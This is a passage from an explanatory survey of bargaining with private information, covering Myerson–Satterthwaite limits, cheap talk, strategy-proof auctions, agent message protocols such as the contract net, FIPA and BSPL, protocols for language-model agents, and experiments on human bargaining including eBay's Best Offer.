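Sealed bids lose 44% of the worthwhile sales but only 16% of the surplus, because the lost sales are the least valuable. The third row is the ultimatum game from the previous section with the seller as proposer. A proposer who knew the other side's limit lost no sales. Without that knowledge, the seller with a minimum of $225,000 asks for $232,500 and turns away many buyers who would have paid more than her minimum. Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out the best protocol for the broker, who keeps the difference between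 what the buyer pays and what the seller gets. A marketplace that sets its fees this way halves the surplus.

Tests of bargaining agents should take the ceiling into account, since an agent that misses some worthwhile deals may still be bargaining well. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem as context for its finding that even the strongest models left some gains unrealised. When the parties make repeated offers, the loss often appears as delay. In Cramton's model in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1984), bargainers have to learn about each other before they can agree, and trade often comes only after a costly wait.

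A good protocol can still have bad equilibria. Under the same sealed-bid rules, it is also an equilibrium for both sides to submit $230,000 whenever that price suits them, but this achieves only 75% of the possible gains from trade. In the worst equilibrium, every buyer bids $220,000 and every seller asks $240,000, so almost no house is sold, yet no one can gain by changing only their own offer.

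### When agents believe free text

An agent can lie in free text, but the text can still be informative if the agent has no reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company that has to give an applicant, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be bored in a job that is too easy and overwhelmed by one that is too hard, she will tell the truth and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

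*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses communication between parties whose interests partly agree. Suppose a garden needs between 0 and 10 hours of work a week, every amount is equally likely, and only the gardener knows the amount. The owner wants to book exactly the hours needed, while the gardener would like one hour more. The owner cannot trust an exact figure from the gardener, because the gardener would add an hour to it.

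But two vague messages can work. The owner books 1.5 hours if the gardener reports light work and 6.5 if the gardener reports heavy work. A gardener who needs 3 hours would like 4, which is equally far from both bookings. A gardener who needs less than 3 hours prefers the smaller booking, and one who needs more prefers the larger. "Light" therefore means 0 to 3 hours and "heavy" means 3 to 10, and the owner's bookings are the averages of those two ranges.

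If the gardener wanted only half an hour extra, three messages could work. If the gardener wanted 2.5 extra hours or more, the owner would learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender reveals only the interval that contains the truth. The sender can reveal more when the two sides' interests are closer.

Talk can also fail because nobody expects it to mean anything. If the company ignores Sally's messages, she may as well write nonsense, and if she writes nonsense, the company is right to ignore her. Farrell and Rabin note that such a "babbling" equilibrium always exists, but they consider it absurd when the two sides share a language and have no reason to deceive each other.

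### Talk before the bids

When the parties have only a price to settle, every buyer wants to appear less interested than they are. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove that when a seller posts a price for a single good, talking beforehand cannot raise either side's expected gain.

In one of their examples, the buyer's value is $100, $50 or $10 and the seller's cost is $40 or nothing. Without talk, the seller charges $50 whatever her cost, so the $10 buyers never get the good. Suppose the $50 buyers identified themselves and all the others sent a different message. The seller would charge the $50 buyers $50, and the others $100 if her cost is $40 or $10 if it is zero. Her average profit would rise from $11.90 to $15.60, and the average buyer's gain from $2.50 to $2.70. But a $50 buyer gains nothing by being honest and expects to gain $24 by sending the other message. All buyers would therefore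 send that message, and the seller would learn nothing.

Sealed bids give talk more scope because they allow many equilibria. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, added a round of talk before the bids and found an equilibrium that could not exist without it. Talk matters there because it affects whether serious bargaining follows. An invented version for the house sale shows how this can work. Each side first writes "keen" or "not keen", and both then bid the price in the table if it suits them:

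| Buyer writes | Seller writes | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Keen | Keen | $229,800 |
| Keen | Not keen | $234,000 |
| Not keen | Keen | $228,000 |
| Not keen | Not keen | No sale |

Buyers with a limit of at least $235,000 and sellers with a minimum of at most $225,000 write "keen". A buyer who feigns indifference pays less to a keen seller but gives up any deal with a seller who is not keen. At a limit of exactly $235,000, a buyer expects to gain $1,750 with either message. Buyers with higher limits lose more without a sale, so they admit they are keen, while those with lower limits prefer to hold out for the better price. Sellers face the same trade-off, so they are honest too.

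Bids alone could not produce this result. Buyers and sellers would each have to name either $228,000 or $234,000, so a high bid and a low ask would set the price at the average, $231,000, instead of $229,800. The buyer at $235,000 would then prefer the low bid.

Sellers seem to face a similar trade-off in real markets. Backus, Blake and Tadelis, in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online negotiations and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to signal that they would accept a lower price for a quick sale. Sellers who are willing to wait for a better price have little reason to do the same.

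The invented equilibrium has an efficiency of 79%, which is better than the 75% from always bidding $230,000 but still below the 84% limit. Talk cannot raise that limit for rational players, because the coordinator in the revelation principle can simulate the conversation along with the bids. Talk can only help them choose among equilibria or give them new ones below the limit.

People are not always that strategic, and in experiments reported in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, by Valley, Thompson and colleagues, they exceeded the limit. Honesty may be part of the reason. Saran's *How Naiveté improves efficiency in trading with preplay communication* (2012) shows that if some traders reveal their values and bid them truthfully, the strategic traders also misrepresent their values less. But *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players*, by Possajennikov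 and Saran, shows that when each side has only two possible values, a fully efficient equilibrium can exist among strategic traders and disappear once some traders bid honestly.

### Talk about more than the price

Talk can add more when the parties care about different things. In another example by Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, a dealer has one car, either red or blue, which cost her $30. Half of the buyers would pay $40 for their favourite colour and nothing for the other. The rest would pay $48 for their favourite and $46 for the other. If the dealer reveals the colour and posts a price without hearing from the buyer, she charges $46 and sells nothing to the first group.

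The buyer now names a favourite colour before learning which car the dealer has. The dealer charges $40 if the car is that colour and $46 if it is not. Her average profit rises from $8 to $9, and the average buyer's gain rises from $0.50 to $2. If both colours are equally likely, no buyer gains by naming the wrong one. Every worthwhile sale now happens. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because the dealer's cost is known and the buyers' values are limited to a few levels.

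Talk can also shift gains from one side to the other. In a third example, before posting her prices, a seller of two goods asks which one the buyer values more. Her average profit rises from $335 to $339, and the buyer's average gain falls from $15 to $11. Staying silent does not help the buyer, because the seller can announce that she will treat silence as one of the answers. A protocol without free text would protect this buyer. The seller could earn $342 if she could commit to prices that depend on her true cost, but the buyer cannot check that cost.

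### Strategy-proof protocols and their price

To bid well in Chatterjee and Samuelson's protocol, an agent needs to know how the other side's values are distributed and to expect the other side to follow the same equilibrium. A strategy-proof protocol requires neither, because reporting honestly is a best choice whatever the others do.

The standard example is the second-price auction in Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a buyer values the house at $235,000. If the best rival bid is $231,000, an honest bid wins at $231,000, and a higher bid would not change the price. A bid of $230,000 would lose the house and the $4,000 gain. If the best rival bid is $237,000, the buyer could win only by paying $2,000 more than the house is worth to them. The buyer's bid affects whether they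 win but not what they pay, so they gain nothing by misstating their value. Bidders also don't have to estimate what the others will do.

The guarantee assumes that bidders do not collude and that the second-highest bid is real. Vickrey worried that a seller might submit a fake bid just below the top one, and suggested that a trustworthy third party collect and certify the bids. The guarantee also covers only the bidders, since a seller with a private minimum would do better by refusing any price below some figure higher than that minimum. If there is only one bidder, that figure is a price the seller names, and efficiency in the uniform case drops to 75%.

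In bargaining, both sides have private information. Extending Vickrey's idea to the house sale would mean that the buyer pays the seller's reported minimum and the seller receives the buyer's reported maximum. Neither side's report would affect its own price, so both could report honestly. But the buyer would pay $225,000 and the seller would receive $235,000, so someone else would have to contribute $10,000. Vickrey found the same drawback in a scheme for a whole market, in which a public agency would have to pay suppliers more than it received from purchasers.

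No cleverer payment rule solves the problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that voluntary trade, a balanced budget and full efficiency are together incompatible with guaranteeing that honesty is each side's best choice when the other side is honest. Guaranteeing that honesty is best whatever the other side does is a stronger requirement that includes this one, so it is incompatible with them too.

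A designer who wants strategy-proof bargaining without a subsidy can fix a price in advance and let each side accept or reject it. Their answers don't change the price, so neither side can gain by bluffing. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that a fixed price can still achieve at least half of the possible gains from trade if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

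The parties can also commit before they learn their own values, as two companies might when they sign a long-term trading agreement. A protocol can then be fully efficient without a subsidy, although honesty is only an equilibrium and a party may later find itself in a trade that it expects to lose from. A later version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites several proofs that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

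## What a written specification of message types can guarantee

In the models so far, both sides always knew whether there was an offer and whether somebody had accepted it. In a real conversation, they may have to guess. A written specification of message types defines what counts as an offer or an acceptance, so neither side has to guess. Its guarantees cover only what the rules mention, but they do not depend on experiments. If the rules make a second acceptance impossible, no agent can send one, whether it is a ten-line script or the best available language model.

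### Finding the proposal in a conversation

In *An Empirical Investigation of Proposals in Collaborative Dialogues*, Di Eugenio, Moore and colleagues (1998) studied 24 typed dialogues in which two people furnish a house together. Each has a budget and a list of furniture that the other cannot see, and they must agree on every purchase. In one dialogue, the first person writes "i have a blue sofa for 300". The second describes a yellow sofa for $350, then adds "yours sounds good".

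The first message became a proposal only after the second person described the yellow sofa, because until then the pair had no other sofa to compare it with. If the yellow sofa had come first, the same words would have been a proposal immediately. Software that labels messages by their wording alone must therefore get one of the two cases wrong.

People also find this hard. Two coders independently labelled 482 utterances, and the researchers measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.72 both for whether an utterance tries to get the partner to do something and for whether it commits the writer. It was only 0.54 for whether an utterance accepts, rejects or postpones an earlier one, which is below the minimum of 0.67 on the scale the researchers used. They suspected that the rarity of such replies lowered the figure, and they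 had not yet refined their instructions for this label. But mistakes about acceptance are especially serious, because acceptance creates the deal.

Commitments did not always follow a clear proposal either. The researchers traced 58 utterances that someone answered with a commitment. Only 25 were complete proposals made when the pair knew enough to decide. Another 12 were themselves commitments, so the reply confirmed what was already settled.

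Some designers omit the acceptance message. *Discourse and Deliberation* (Walker, 1994) describes a simulation called Design-World, in which two programs plan the furniture for a two-room house. One program proposes a green rug for the study. The other proposes a green lamp without rejecting the rug, so the rug counts as accepted. When the first program proposes a green couch, the second rejects it and suggests a purple one.

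This saves a message for every item on which the programs agree, but it makes consent look the same as inattention. Walker's programs have limited working memory and reject a proposal if they recall an option they rate higher. A program that fails to recall the purple couch therefore accepts the green one by default. Partners with a shared score may tolerate that. In the house sale, the same rule could let the sale go through because the seller's rejection was lost in transit.

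*Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing* (Traum and Allen, 1994) argues that a request obliges the hearer to accept or reject it and to make the decision known, so silence breaks the obligation. The obligation holds even if the hearer doesn't want to help. A politician at a press conference, for example, owes reporters a response but may try to reveal nothing in it. Traum and Allen applied this idea in a program that plans rail freight with a user. The program keeps a list of unmet obligations and deals with them before pursuing its own plans.

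An agent can break an obligation that conflicts with its goals, and others can then hold it accountable. A forced response in a typed protocol is stricter than an obligation because the software blocks every other move.

### The contract net

The contract net is an early and influential protocol for proposals between programs. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed it for networks of computers that share out work among themselves. In the main example, a network maps vehicle traffic. Some of its computers have sensors but little processing power, while others can process signals but have no sensors. They find each other in four steps:

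1. A computer with a task to hand out, called the manager, announces it. The announcement describes the task briefly and states who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes.
2. Computers that qualify compare the announcements they have received and bid. In the example, each sensor computer waits to find the nearest manager and then sends it a position and a list of sensors.
3. The manager chooses one or more bidders and sends each an award, which specifies the sensors to use.
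4. The chosen computers, called contractors, do the work and report the results.

Bids are binding, so a computer that has bid for two tasks may win both and then has to queue them. Smith considered letting winners refuse, but this would have required at least one extra message per award. Managers also save messages by not telling losing bidders that they lost. A computer can refuse only when a manager awards it a task directly, without inviting bids, and it then has to give a reason.

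A manager that receives no bids cannot determine whether to wait, relax the requirements or give up. Smith therefore let managers request an immediate reply, in which a computer can report that it is busy, does not qualify or ranks other tasks higher.

FIPA (2002), the standards organisation for agent software, adopted the contract net and added explicit rejections. An initiator sends several agents a call for proposals with a deadline. Each agent either refuses or proposes terms, such as a price and a completion time. After the deadline, the initiator accepts one proposal, several or none, and rejects the rest. An agent whose proposal is accepted is committed to the task and later reports either that it has completed the task or that it has failed.

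An agent is bound by its proposal as soon as the initiator accepts it, but the initiator never has to accept any proposal. In the basic version of the protocol, the initiator cannot make a counterproposal. In FIPA's iterated version, the initiator can drop some agents and send the others a revised call to seek better terms.

The deadline for proposals stops a silent agent from holding up the initiator, and late proposals are rejected automatically. However, the iterated version sets no limit on the number of rounds, so its rules do not guarantee that the exchange will end. Any receiver can also reply that it did not understand a message, which may end the exchange and cancel commitments made in it. FIPA expressly leaves some practical problems to the designer, including what happens when an action is cancelled or the exchange ends unexpectedly.

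Vidal points out in *Contract Net Task Allocation* that the contract net does not specify how much an agent should bid. One simple option is to bid the marginal cost, which is the extra cost of adding the task to those the agent already has. Suppose a courier already driving across town could deliver a parcel for an extra $5, and the only rival would need $20. If the winner is paid its own bid, the first courier gains by bidding $19 instead of $5. If the winner is paid the lowest losing bid, an honest bid of $5 is best, by Vickrey's reasoning. Both systems would use the same message types in the same order, but only the second would be strategy-proof for the couriers.

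### What an acceptance means

A rule about who may send which message next does not specify what the message commits its sender to. Agent languages such as FIPA's and the earlier KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) drew on a theory from the philosophy of language that treats communication as a form of action. Chopra and Singh (2011), in *Agent Communication*, give the example of a judge who makes a couple married by declaring them so. An acceptance can likewise create a deal.

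FIPA (2002) defines each message type in its library by the sender's state of mind. The basic type is "inform". An agent may inform another that *p* only if it believes *p* and does not think the other already has a view on whether *p* is true. The intended effect is that the other comes to believe *p*.

FIPA defines its negotiation message types in terms of the inform message. To make a proposal, an agent informs the receiver that it will adopt the intention to act once the receiver wants it to and the conditions are met. To accept a proposal, an agent informs the proposer that it intends the proposer to carry out the action once a stated condition holds. To reject one, it informs the proposer that it has no such intention and gives a reason.

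In FIPA's example, a buyer asks for 50 boxes of plums at a price below 10, and the seller proposes a price of 5. The buyer can reject the proposal with the reason "price-too-high", which is similar to the critiques that Jennings and colleagues recommended. Formally, though, the sender only has to believe that the reason is true, not that it explains the rejection.

The main objection is that nobody can check an agent's beliefs. If the buyer's agent accepts the plums without intending to take them, it violates FIPA's definition, but its messages look exactly like an honest buyer's. FIPA left insincere agents outside the scope of its specification. It also acknowledged that it had not solved the problem of testing whether an agent conforms to the formal definitions.

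Chopra and Singh argue that a test of compliance should use only information that the agents involved can access. They prefer to define each message by the public commitments it creates. We can record a commitment as who owes what to whom, and under what condition. When the buyer in the house sale proposes $228,000, the buyer becomes committed to paying that sum if the seller accepts and hands over the house. When the seller accepts, the seller becomes committed to handing it over. Anyone with the message log can work out these commitments without knowing what either agent was thinking.

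The same words can create different commitments in different trades. A shop that quotes a price is usually offering to sell at that price, while a broker who quotes a stock price is usually just reporting the last transaction.

In another of Chopra and Singh's examples, a protocol allows a bookseller to send an updated offer after the buyer has accepted the first one. If the buyer treats an offer as a commitment and the seller does not, they will disagree about what the update does, and they cannot resolve the disagreement using a diagram that shows only the order of messages.

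Chopra and Singh acknowledge that many protocols specify only the order of messages and seem to work fairly well. The agents' designers agree privately on what the messages mean and build that meaning into their software. This becomes a problem when someone replaces an agent, because the new designer has to know about that agreement. For similar reasons, Chopra and Singh doubt that a dozen general message types can serve every application.

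The log of public commitments shows that the seller owes 50 boxes of plums, but not whether the plums arrived or were edible, and someone still has to enforce the debt.

### A protocol based on information

The Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL) has no list of states and no fixed order of moves. For each message, the designer specifies what the sender must already know and what new information the sender adds. Joshi, Singh and Chopra, in *Ahoy*, illustrate it with a purchase:

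| Message | From and to | Sender must know | Sender adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for quote | Buyer to seller | – | ID, item |
| Quote | Seller to buyer | ID, item | Price |
| Accept | Buyer to seller | ID, item, price | Address, response |
| Reject | Buyer to seller | ID, item, price | Outcome, response |
| Ship | Seller to shipper | ID, item, address | Shipped |
| Deliver | Shipper to buyer | ID, item, address | Outcome |
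| Completed | Buyer to seller | ID, item, price | Satisfaction |

Each piece of information can get a value only once per purchase, and most of the protocol follows from that. Accepting and rejecting both add a "response", so the buyer can do only one of them. The seller cannot order shipping before the buyer accepts, because the address comes with the acceptance. The seller cannot revise a quote, because a purchase has only one price. There is no counteroffer, so a buyer who wants another price has to start a new purchase with a new ID.

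Every message adds something new, and accepting rules out rejecting, so a purchase cannot take more than six messages. But it can stop before it is finished, because the table sets no deadline and does not require a buyer to answer a quote.

The rules also let the buyer send "completed" immediately after receiving a quote, or even after rejecting it, which the designers probably did not intend. This is possible because the message requires only the ID, item and price. If it also required the address and the outcome, the buyer could send it only after a delivery. Software can search a formal specification for gaps like this before anyone uses it, which is harder with a prose description.

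Joshi and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, play the buyer. An ordinary program called an adapter works out which messages the rules currently allow. The model chooses among them and fills in the missing information. In one run, it asked for quotes for a pen, received offers of $5 and $4, and accepted the cheaper one. In another, it played two roles in two protocols at the same time, with 20 messages in total.

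The adapter never had to block a message in the reported runs, but there were only a few runs and no comparison with a model working without an adapter. The adapter guaranteed that only legal messages were sent, whatever the model produced. The choice of pen still depended on the model, because accepting the $5 offer would also have been legal.

### Legal moves and good deals

A written specification of message types lets a program check whether each message is legal, but it can't by itself guarantee that a negotiation ends or that both sides have the same record of the deal. To ensure that the negotiation ends, the designer also has to limit the number of rounds, give every reply a deadline and define what happens when a deadline passes. For both sides to have the same record, each acceptance has to refer to one proposal, as in Palm and colleagues' system, and a shared log has to settle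 the order of messages that cross in transit.

A written specification of message types does not stop the seller's agent from accepting $224,000 for the house when the owner's minimum is $225,000. The owner could register that minimum with the software, which would then block the sale. The software would still allow a sale at $225,001, even to a buyer who would have paid $235,000.

A designer can also try to write fairness into the rules. For example, both sides could report their limits to the software, which would choose the price that maximizes the product of their gains. If the seller honestly reports a limit of $225,000 and the buyer honestly reports $235,000, that price is $230,000. But if the buyer claims a limit of $231,000, the price falls to $228,000, and the software cannot detect the lie.

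Agents can also do better or worse with the same message types. Walker compared programs that only proposed a piece of furniture with programs that first stated how many points it was worth, a fact their partner already had in memory. When the programs had little working memory and searching it took no effort, these reminders made the results worse because they displaced information about other furniture. When searching memory took a lot of effort, the reminders made the dialogues more efficient. The best strategy therefore depended on the agents' abilities, which a specification of message types does not control.

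### Protocols for language-model agents

Some recent designs for language models return to the contract net. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) describes a network in which personal agents exchange typed calls for proposals, offers, acceptances and rejections. A gateway checks the format of every message before delivering it. Counteroffers have a separate format, with fields for the proposed terms, how long they are valid and the conditions for accepting them.

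The agents in their tests were scripted Python programs, not language models. In a twelve-hour run with 12 agents, typical delays stayed at a few milliseconds, and all 806 rounds that the researchers classed as valid were complete. But a round could count as complete without a decision. In the two-minute runs under the same policy, the agents sent offers that nobody accepted or rejected, and those rounds still counted as complete. The tests are therefore evidence that the network can carry typed offers reliably, but they provide little evidence about whether language models would use them to reach agreements.

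Joshi and colleagues describe A2A (Agent2Agent), a well-known protocol, as a way for one agent to delegate tasks to another, with support for status updates and clarification. They object that delegation is its only communicative act, which does not suit agents that represent independent parties. For example, a buyer's agent cannot simply assign the seller's agent the task of selling for less.

Joshi and colleagues favour a competing approach, so they have a reason to stress A2A's limits. But if their description is right, agents bargaining over A2A must also agree on what counts as an offer, a counteroffer or a rejection. One experiment adds a format for alternating offers to A2A. Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market for language-model agents, has its own action types.

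The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a standard for online shopping that agents can use over A2A or ordinary web connections. According to Joshi and colleagues, it has no formal specification and uses only requests and responses. Requests and responses are enough to buy something at a posted price. A request could also contain an offer and the response a rejection, but both sides would need to know how to interpret them. Payment is separate from negotiation, since a system can transfer an agreed sum whether or not the parties haggled over it.

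A standard without counteroffers may therefore favour posted prices. In the house example with private limits, posted prices realised less of the possible gain than sealed bids did. But competition can matter more than the right to make a counteroffer. The agent that bought the pen could not haggle, but it paid $4 instead of $5 because it had quotes from two sellers.

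## Experiments with people bargaining by offer or by conversation

A protocol determines which moves are legal, but people may use those moves in ways that bargaining theory does not predict. The best-known example is the ultimatum game, in which a responder who cares only about money should accept a single cent. In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982), proposers asked to keep only about 65% of the sum on average. In the house sale, that corresponds to a buyer's offer of $228,500.

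In *Bargaining Process and Channel Efficiency*, Haruvy, Katok and Pavlov (2020) report that later research found responders often reject low offers and rarely reject an equal split. In earlier experiments where a manufacturer made a retailer a single contract offer, retailers rejected between 11% and 26% of the offers.

A seller who can only accept or reject an offer can punish a greedy buyer at little cost. If the buyer offers the seller $2,000 of a $10,000 surplus, rejecting the offer costs the seller $2,000 and the buyer $8,000. Rejecting an offer of $4,000 costs the seller twice as much and the buyer only $6,000. If the protocol allowed a counteroffer, the seller could object without destroying the deal.

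Responders might reject an offer because they resent it, or because they want to teach the proposer a lesson. Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (1999) separated these motives with a version in which proposers never learned how the responder had reacted to an unequal offer. Rejection rates stayed high even though rejecting could not teach the proposer anything, but they were lower than in a control group where proposers did find out, so both motives seem to matter.

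### Letting the proposer try again

In the ultimatum game, a rejection ends the talks. Haruvy and colleagues tested what happens when bargaining can continue after a rejection. In their experiment, a manufacturer makes a product for 20 a unit and sells it to a retailer, who can sell 100 − *p* units at a price of *p*. Their combined profit is highest, at 1,600, when the retailer orders 40 units and sells them at 60 each.

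The contract affects both the total profit and how they share it. If the manufacturer charges 60 a unit, the retailer's best order is 20 units. The manufacturer then earns 800 and the retailer 400, so their efficiency is 75%. If the manufacturer instead charges 40 a unit plus a fixed fee of 300, the retailer orders 30 units, and the manufacturer earns 900 and the retailer 600. The best contract for the manufacturer charges 20 a unit and takes the profit through the fee.

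Some manufacturers could make only one offer. Others had five minutes to make as many offers as they liked, and if the retailer accepted none of them, they could make a final ultimatum. In both versions, only the manufacturer could propose, and nobody could send messages. The main difference is therefore that manufacturers in the second version could make another offer after a rejection, up to the final ultimatum. If players care only about money, the extra five minutes should not matter, because the manufacturer can still take everything with that ultimatum.

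In practice they mattered a good deal. These are the averages for contracts with a fixed fee, from 72 people in each version who played 15 rounds with changing partners:

| | One offer | Repeated offers (last offer made) |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | 43.0 | 36.2 |
| Fixed fee | 419 | 463 |
| Manufacturer's profit if accepted | 962 | 888 |
| Retailer's profit if accepted | 449 | 601 |
| Talks that failed | 10.2% | 5.7% |
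| Efficiency | 78.5% | 86.5% |

The retailer gained most, although the rule did not let retailers make offers. The manufacturer's profit did not differ significantly between the versions. Manufacturers who could try again opened with offers much like the single offers, then cut the price per unit while leaving the fee roughly unchanged. Haruvy and colleagues attribute the higher efficiency mainly to the better contracts. By a rough calculation from their averages, better contracts account for about half of the efficiency gain and fewer failures for the rest, but the fall in failures is only weakly significant.

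More practice does not seem to explain the result. When the researchers ran the single-offer version for 40 rounds, people stopped improving after the first 10 to 15. The researchers also barred manufacturers in half of the repeated-offer groups from making an offer worse for the retailer than the previous one. This one-way concession rule, which some designers write into their protocols, made no noticeable difference.

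Retailers were also more likely, between two offers worth the same to them, to accept the one that improved more on the offer before it. In the researchers' statistical model, 100 points gained through the latest concession raised the chance of acceptance about as much as another 109 points of profit. A manufacturer could exploit this by opening with a terrible offer. To calculate the best sequence of offers to such a retailer, the researchers had to set a minimum for the retailer's profit, because otherwise the best opening fee was arbitrarily high.

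Comola and Fafchamps (*Experimental Evidence on Covert Bargaining Markets*, 2025) studied a market in which people bargained over several trades without seeing each other's bids. Bargaining doubled efficiency compared with a mechanism without it, and buyers gained the most. But some players reduced the total surplus by holding out for too large a share of it without knowing its size.

### Sealed bids with and without talk

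When both sides have private limits and all values are equally likely, they can in theory capture at most 84% of the possible gains. Radner and Schotter (1989), in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, ran eight experiments with sealed bids, and their subjects captured a large part of the gains. Although the rules have many equilibria, the subjects' bids resembled the one that yields 84%, in which a bid rises in a straight line with the bidder's value.

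Sealed bids may still be a poor choice for people. *Efficiency of Alternative Bargaining Procedures*, a review of experiments on bargaining over a single issue, found that simultaneous offers did worse than letting either the buyer or the seller offer first. The uniform-value theory predicts the opposite ranking. One possible reason is that a responder who sees a price has an easy decision, while two people who shade their sealed bids a little too much fail to make a deal.

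Valley and colleagues compared sealed bids alone with sealed bids after a conversation, either written or face to face. The theory again predicted quite well who would trade when there was no conversation, but people who conversed first exceeded the ceiling, especially when they met in person. In *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman used the same three conditions to study how communication helps people do better than the theory predicts.

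In the straight-line equilibrium, the buyer and seller miss only house sales that would gain them less than $5,000 in total, so people who do better must be completing some of those sales. For example, if the seller's minimum is $229,000 and the buyer's maximum is $231,000, in equilibrium the seller asks $231,000 and the buyer bids $229,000, so they lose a sale that would have gained them $2,000 in total. If people missed only sales with a total gain below $2,500, their efficiency would be about 96%.

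Valley and colleagues attribute the improvement to what they call dyadic strategies. Without talking, each person bases their bid only on their own value. After talking, a pair can settle on one price that reflects both values, such as $230,000, and both submit it. Their bids then meet even if the gap between their values is small.

Coordination cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the ceiling already allows for any conversation between people who lie whenever it benefits them. People can exceed it only if at least some of them reveal more than is in their own interest.

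In *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) cite experiments in which people consistently told each other more than the theory of cheap talk predicts. Some may dislike lying, and others may start from the truth and think only a step or two about how to shade it. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining*, Saran shows that the theory can match the experiments if even a small share of traders always tell the truth.

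The advantage of meeting in person also suggests that honesty or trust matters. If people only needed to coordinate on a number, written messages should work just as well, since a pair can agree on $230,000 in writing as easily as across a table. McGinn and colleagues stress disclosure and reciprocity, where one person reveals something and the other responds in kind, which is probably easier to start in person. But these experiments did not vary honesty separately from coordination, so how much each contributes is unclear.

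Talk does not always help. Backus and colleagues mention an experiment in which the seller had a reason to mislead the buyer about the goods. Communication made buyers more suspicious and breakdown more common. Another experiment showed drawbacks to communication with more than two players. What people say can also change the division. In *Walking the Talk in Multiparty Bargaining*, some kinds of argument moved the parties away from equal splits, whether the arguments arose spontaneously or the researchers introduced them before the game.

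### Bargaining without turns or messages

The advantage of looser rules that Haruvy and colleagues found may not hold in every case. *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (Camerer, Nave and Smith, 2019) removed much more of the protocol and found lower efficiency, although in a harder situation.

In one experiment, 110 students bargained in pairs over sums from $1 to $6, all equally likely. Only one player in each pair knew the sum. They had ten seconds to agree on how much the uninformed player would get, and the informed player kept the rest. Each player could move a marker along a scale at any time, in any direction, and they had a deal if their markers met and stayed together for a second and a half. There was no turn order, no separate acceptance step and no way to send text. Each student played 120 rounds with changing partners.

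Even here, theory makes predictions that do not depend on the protocol. Suppose every pair always agreed on an equal split. An informed player with $6 could then act as if there were only $2, pay the other player $1 and keep $5. To remove this temptation, bargaining has to fail more often when the informed player acts as if the sum is small. In one equilibrium with equal splits, an honest player with $6 always gets a deal and keeps $3. Acting as if the sum were $5 would leave $3.50 but succeed only six times in seven, for the same average of $3.

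Camerer and colleagues worked out two equilibria. In the first, all deals are equal splits. In the second, the largest sums are split unequally so that every negotiation over $4 or more succeeds.

| Sum | Deals if always equal | Deals if efficiency comes first | Actual deals | Uninformed player's average payoff per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 29% | 40% | 42% | $0.63 |
| $2 | 43% | 60% | 48% | $1.05 |
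| $3 | 57% | 80% | 54% | $1.44 |
| $4 | 71% | 100% | 69% | $1.77 |
| $5 | 86% | 100% | 73% | $1.93 |
| $6 | 100% | 100% | 81% | $2.13 |

As predicted, deals became more frequent as the sum grew. But nearly a fifth of the negotiations over $6 failed, which neither equilibrium allows. The students obtained 68% of the available money, compared with 76% in the first equilibrium and 90% in the second. Knowing how much money was at stake was worth little when the sum was small, but $1.74 per deal when it was $6.

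The short deadline probably contributed to the failures. More than half of the deals came in the last two seconds, and a pair that was still apart after eight and a half seconds could no longer make a deal. Opening positions were also correlated with outcomes, though they may partly reflect how stubborn a player already was. When the uninformed player's first demand was a dollar higher, the chance of a deal was about five percentage points lower, while their payoff from a deal was only about three cents higher. When the informed player's first offer was a dollar higher, the uninformed player got about 40 cents more.

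Camerer and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment that used the same sums but let the informed player make a single ultimatum. The pattern of payoffs and failures was similar, so free movement did not remove the problem that private information creates. Free-form messages did not remove it either in another earlier experiment with one informed player, where disagreements still broadly followed the theory. The exceptionally high efficiency after conversation comes from experiments in which both sides had private information.

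### Adding messages to eBay's offers

eBay's Best Offer system resembles the looser typed protocols. A seller lists an item at a fixed price and lets buyers propose a lower one. The seller can accept, decline or counter each offer, and the buyer can respond to a counteroffer in the same ways. Each offer expires after 48 hours.

In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020) found that a third of the eBay negotiations in a large American data set ended in immediate agreement, as models without private information predict. But Freyberger and Larsen, in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets*, estimate that for the median product, 43% of eBay negotiations end without a deal even when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

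Buyers and sellers bargaining on eBay's German site could originally send each other only numbers. On May 23, 2016, eBay let them attach a message of up to 250 characters to an offer on the website, but buyers using the mobile app still could not send or read messages. Backus and colleagues used this difference as a natural experiment, with 3.3 million negotiations from four weeks before the change to four weeks after it.

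They could not simply compare negotiations with and without messages. About 31% of the buyers' messages and 23% of the sellers' messages led to a sale, compared with 44% of all negotiations in the main sample, so messages would have looked harmful. But people wrote more often about expensive items, which are harder to sell, and perhaps also to justify an aggressive offer. The researchers therefore estimated the effect in three steps:

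1. Among buyers on the website, the success rate rose by 0.46 percentage points after the change. Some of this could have been a general trend.
2. Among buyers on the app, it rose by only 0.06 points. The difference between the two groups was 0.40 points, or 0.42 after adjusting for things such as price, type of item, holidays and weather.
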